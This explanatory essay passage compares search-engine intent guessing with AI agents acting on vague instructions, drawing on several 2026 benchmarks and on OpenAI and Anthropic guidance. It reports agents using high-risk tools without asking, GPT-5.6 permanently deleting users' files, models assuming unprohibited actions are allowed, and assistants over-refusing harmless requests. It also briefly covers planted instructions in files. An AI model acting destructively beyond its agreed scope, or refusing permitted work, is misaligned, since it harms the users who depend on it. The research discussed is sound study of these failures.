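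Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Bench*, measured how badly agents do when acting on faulty instructions. They began with tasks that at least two of three models had completed from the original wording. They then used language models to add one of four kinds of fault to each instruction, and tested seven models on the faulty versions. Some tasks involved files or databases that the agent could inspect. In others, the agent called online services without seeing how they worked.

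| Fault in the instruction | Fall in score, files and databases | Fall in score, online services | Gain from asking, files and databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or altered goal | 44% | 18% | 9 points |
| False assumption | 41% | 34% | 8 points |
| Missing or wrong detail | 50% | 20% | 20 points |
| Ambiguous wording | 46% | 13% | 15 points |

The falls are measured between agents given faulty instructions without being able to ask questions and the same agents given the original instructions. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the researchers created certain faults by changing the goal or a specific value, so an agent that followed the changed instruction perfectly would still have failed.

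Asking helped every model with every kind of fault on the file and database tasks. The paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for GPT-5.2, but leaving that model out changes the average gains by little more than a point. On the online services, asking lowered scores, by 25 points for ambiguous wording. After starting a conversation, some agents stopped using the strict format that the services required. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up. The result is weak evidence against asking, because these failures came from how the models handled the exchange and all seven models are now old.

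The agents' success also varied with the simulated user's personality. Bao and colleagues gave the users five personalities, and agents succeeded in 57% of tasks with users who avoided giving details, compared with 67% to 70% with logical or impulsive ones.

### When there is no second attempt

Search engines can guess what a query means because people can easily correct a wrong guess. Someone who searches for "jaguar" and gets cars can type "jaguar habitat" a few seconds later, and the query log keeps that correction as evidence of what they meant. If an agent asked to delete a charity's files permanently deletes its contracts, the user can still explain that they only meant the drafts, but the explanation won't restore the contracts.

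In the rule for asking, L is the loss from a wrong reading, and an irreversible mistake makes it very large. If replacing a lost contract takes 20 hours and asking a question takes one minute, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure of its reading.

The agents in *Drift-Bench* were much less careful than that. When an instruction contained a false assumption or lacked a detail, they asked a useful question before using high-risk tools, or avoided those tools, in only about 29% of the tasks involving them. When the goal was unclear, they did so in nearly 60%. The measure counts any high-risk action taken without a question as unsafe, even if the agent had already found the missing detail by looking. Agents therefore acted before asking in the other 71% of tasks, but they could have done damage in far fewer.

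OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. This happened when people gave the model full access to their computer without a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the system. The model tried to change a setting for a temporary folder and wiped the user's home directory instead. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that investor Matt Shumer lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

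OpenAI called the home-directory fault an honest mistake and said it was extremely rare. It was an error in carrying out a task, so it is little evidence of how often models misread requests. But a misreading that led to the same command would have done the same damage, and the user could not have undone it by rewording the request.

### Limits that nobody states

Broder's classes and their successors sort requests by what the person wants to achieve. The manager wants a tidier folder, but she also has limits on how the agent tidies it. It mustn't delete accounts that the charity has to keep, or move a spreadsheet that another document reads from. She probably wouldn't think to mention either. XYBench can't show whether an agent would respect such limits, because it tests advice rather than actions.

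According to eWeek, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, warned that the model could assume actions were permitted unless explicitly prohibited. An agent that assumes this will treat anything the manager forgot to prohibit as permitted.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a test of unstated requirements. In the paper's main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

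TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. Each task has a full instruction, which states all five, and a partial one, which covers at most two and, in 39% of tasks, none. The agent can work out the missing requirements from the project's files or by running the program. After each failed attempt, a simulated user reports a visible problem, such as a double charge. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

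| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 11% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |

The eight strongest models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points when they received the partial instruction. This measure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts missing one requirement out of five as complete failure. The share of individual requirements they met fell by 23 to 43 points, which is still a lot.

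The same eight models did even worse when the researchers told them to read the partial instruction literally and treat it as complete. On the first attempt, they met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer requirements than when told to treat it as evidence. Feedback helped, but the models often fixed the reported case and left the underlying rule broken. For example, an agent might refund one customer's double charge without preventing the next double charge.

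Missing requirements are common in real work as well. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 48% could not have been inferred from the project, so an agent that only investigates the project will miss many of them, however thorough it is.

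### No crowd to learn from

Click entropy and estimates of each reading's popularity depend on many people typing the same query. Thousands of people may well tell an agent to clean up the old files in a folder, but each means a different folder. Even if 80% of them wanted archiving, that figure wouldn't show whether a particular charity's 2019 contracts are still in force.

A language model does have a crowd of sorts, because it has learned from the work of many people. *SWE-Clar* shows how much that helps an agent working for one particular client. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. A model that knows the complete requirements plays the client. The researchers ran two models under three conditions and counted the tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

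| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Knowledge of other people's software was rarely enough. When agents asked no questions, some of their failures may have been technicalities. The tests ran each program in a way the client had specified, so an agent that hadn't asked could have built something sensible that the tests couldn't run. But even when given every requirement, the two models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks, so part of the difficulty is the programming itself.

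Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the outer columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The strongest of the nine models in the main test, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Agents also sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. When the researchers later tested them on initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong, depending on the model.

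Asking more questions doesn't always help, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 underspecified software tasks and found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The person may also be unable to answer. *RealSWE* (2026) points out that people leave information out of software requests because they don't realise it is useful or haven't worked out what they want.

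### Whose instruction is it?

The text in a search box normally comes from the person searching. Even pseudo-relevance feedback uses document text only as a clue to what that person wants.

An agent also reads documents, and some of them contain orders. Suppose the charity's folder includes the note "delete everything from before 2024". The manager may have written it, or a former colleague, or an attacker hoping an agent would find it. The company that set up the agent may also have told it never to delete financial records. Google's overview mistook text for a command in a simpler case, when the word "disregard" was meant to be defined.

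The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, deals with this by ranking instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then those of the product's developer, then the user's instructions. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Under these rules, the agent should follow the company's ban on deleting financial records even if the manager asks for a thorough clean-up, and it shouldn't treat the note as an order.

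The system should still read a note it finds with the files. In 100 failed TiGanEval attempts, Liu and colleagues found 25 in which the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and another 10 in which it had followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. A note reading "auditors need these until 2028" is good evidence that the files matter, whoever wrote it. OpenAI allowed for something like this in October 2025, when it clarified that a tool's output can sometimes carry implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended effects.

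### Refusing because of a misread purpose

A search engine that misreads a query usually still returns something, but an assistant that misreads a request can refuse it. If the charity's folder were called "complaints", an agent might suspect the manager of destroying evidence and decline to touch it, when she only wanted to remove duplicates.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases with CarryOnBench, a test containing 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, somebody asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media because they are taking a marketing course. For each request, the researchers listed harmless information that would serve the real purpose, with 18 items on average, and measured how much of it 14 models supplied.

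Given only the request, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information. When the request included its purpose, they supplied between 25.1% and 72.1%, so they had much more of the information than they first supplied. Refusals explain only part of the difference. A stated purpose also shows which information would be useful, and without one a model could score badly by answering the literal question and never mentioning marketing.

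The researchers also simulated 5,970 longer conversations. In some, the user explained the purpose after the first response. In the others, the user only objected, reworded the request or made remarks such as "I see, okay."

| Model | Request alone | Purpose stated at the outset | Conversation with an explanation | Conversation without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 75% | 49% |
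| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 29% |

Explaining later worked better than explaining at the outset for 13 of the 14 models, by 1 to 27 percentage points, but this comparison favours conversations because they gave the models several responses to cover the checklist. Comparing kinds of message is more useful. Responses covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average when the user had just explained their purpose, and 7.1 points less when the user had challenged the model without adding anything. A searcher can often fix a misreading by changing the words, but a user whose purpose the assistant has misread needs to explain that purpose, and may not realise that the assistant has misunderstood it.

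Explanations also made some models less safe. The share of conversations with at least one harmful response rose from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. Some increase was likely anyway, because the starting figures are based on one response and the later ones on the worst of about four, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two models as easily.

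Zheng and colleagues assumed that every user was honest. A real assistant can't check whether a user is taking a marketing course, so it can't simply believe every explanation. It can give the harmless information that most people with that purpose would need and withhold the parts that would help an impersonator.

### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* contains almost the same request as the charity's. One risk it lists is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. They should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI also sets defaults for unstated preferences, and a model can drop some of them if the context or the user's history suggests something else.

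OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two rules for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent may act only within limits that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose any that can't be undone. The summaries of later updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to these rules.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives less detailed guidance. It asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Anthropic says it generally prefers judgement to specific rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, but it keeps a few fixed prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

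OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for more detailed guidance, because an assistant rarely knows a person's full situation and specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. Both approaches rule out deleting everything in the charity's folder. OpenAI's rules make it easier for an outsider to identify exactly what an agent did wrong, such as permanently deleting files it could have moved. Anthropic's approach may work better for a limit that no rule mentions.

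These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which isn't evidence of what the models do. OpenAI calls its rules partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. For example, OpenAI had required agents to stay within an agreed scope since September 2025, yet according to the warning about GPT-5.6, that 2026 model could treat anything not prohibited as allowed.

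*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how closely OpenAI's models follow the rules. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging the older models by recent rules.

### Can an agent check before it acts?

Agents also have some advantages over search engines. A search engine that receives "jaguar" has very little information about what the user means, while an agent can open the folder and look. It might find that "budget_v3" replaced "budget_v2", or that a colleague edited a ten-year-old policy last week. It can also show the manager what it plans to do, try the change on a copy, and undo it if she objects.

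Looking helps an agent most when a mistake causes a visible failure. On TiGanEval's software tasks, where agents could run the program and see what broke, the eight strongest models met 56% to 81% as many requirements with the partial instruction as with the full one. On the research tasks, where agents mostly had to read records, the range was 30% to 66%. The charity's folder is more like the research tasks, because no error message appears when an agent deletes a contract that is still in force.

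Agents also don't always use what they find. In 21 of the 100 failed attempts, the agent ran the program and the output showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Liu and colleagues tried making agents plan before they acted, but this didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tested it on, partly because the agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

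A preview works well when there is little to check. OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*, describe a ChatGPT feature from November 2026 that shows people the shop, items, total and card, then waits for their approval before an agent pays. Most people can check those details in a few seconds. But if the preview lists 300 files to delete, the manager might approve it without reading to the end. Experienced users of Claude Code already skip step-by-step approval in many of their sessions.

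Undo is the most valuable of these advantages because it makes a wrong guess easy to correct, as it is in search. If the agent moves the old files into an archive folder and tells the manager where they are, it can act on its best reading with much less risk. She still has to notice the mistake while the archive exists, and a missing contract may not matter to anyone until the next dispute. Moving files can also break a colleague's spreadsheet immediately. And if the agent emails the whole staff that it has removed the old files, it can put the files back, but it can't take back the message once people have read it.
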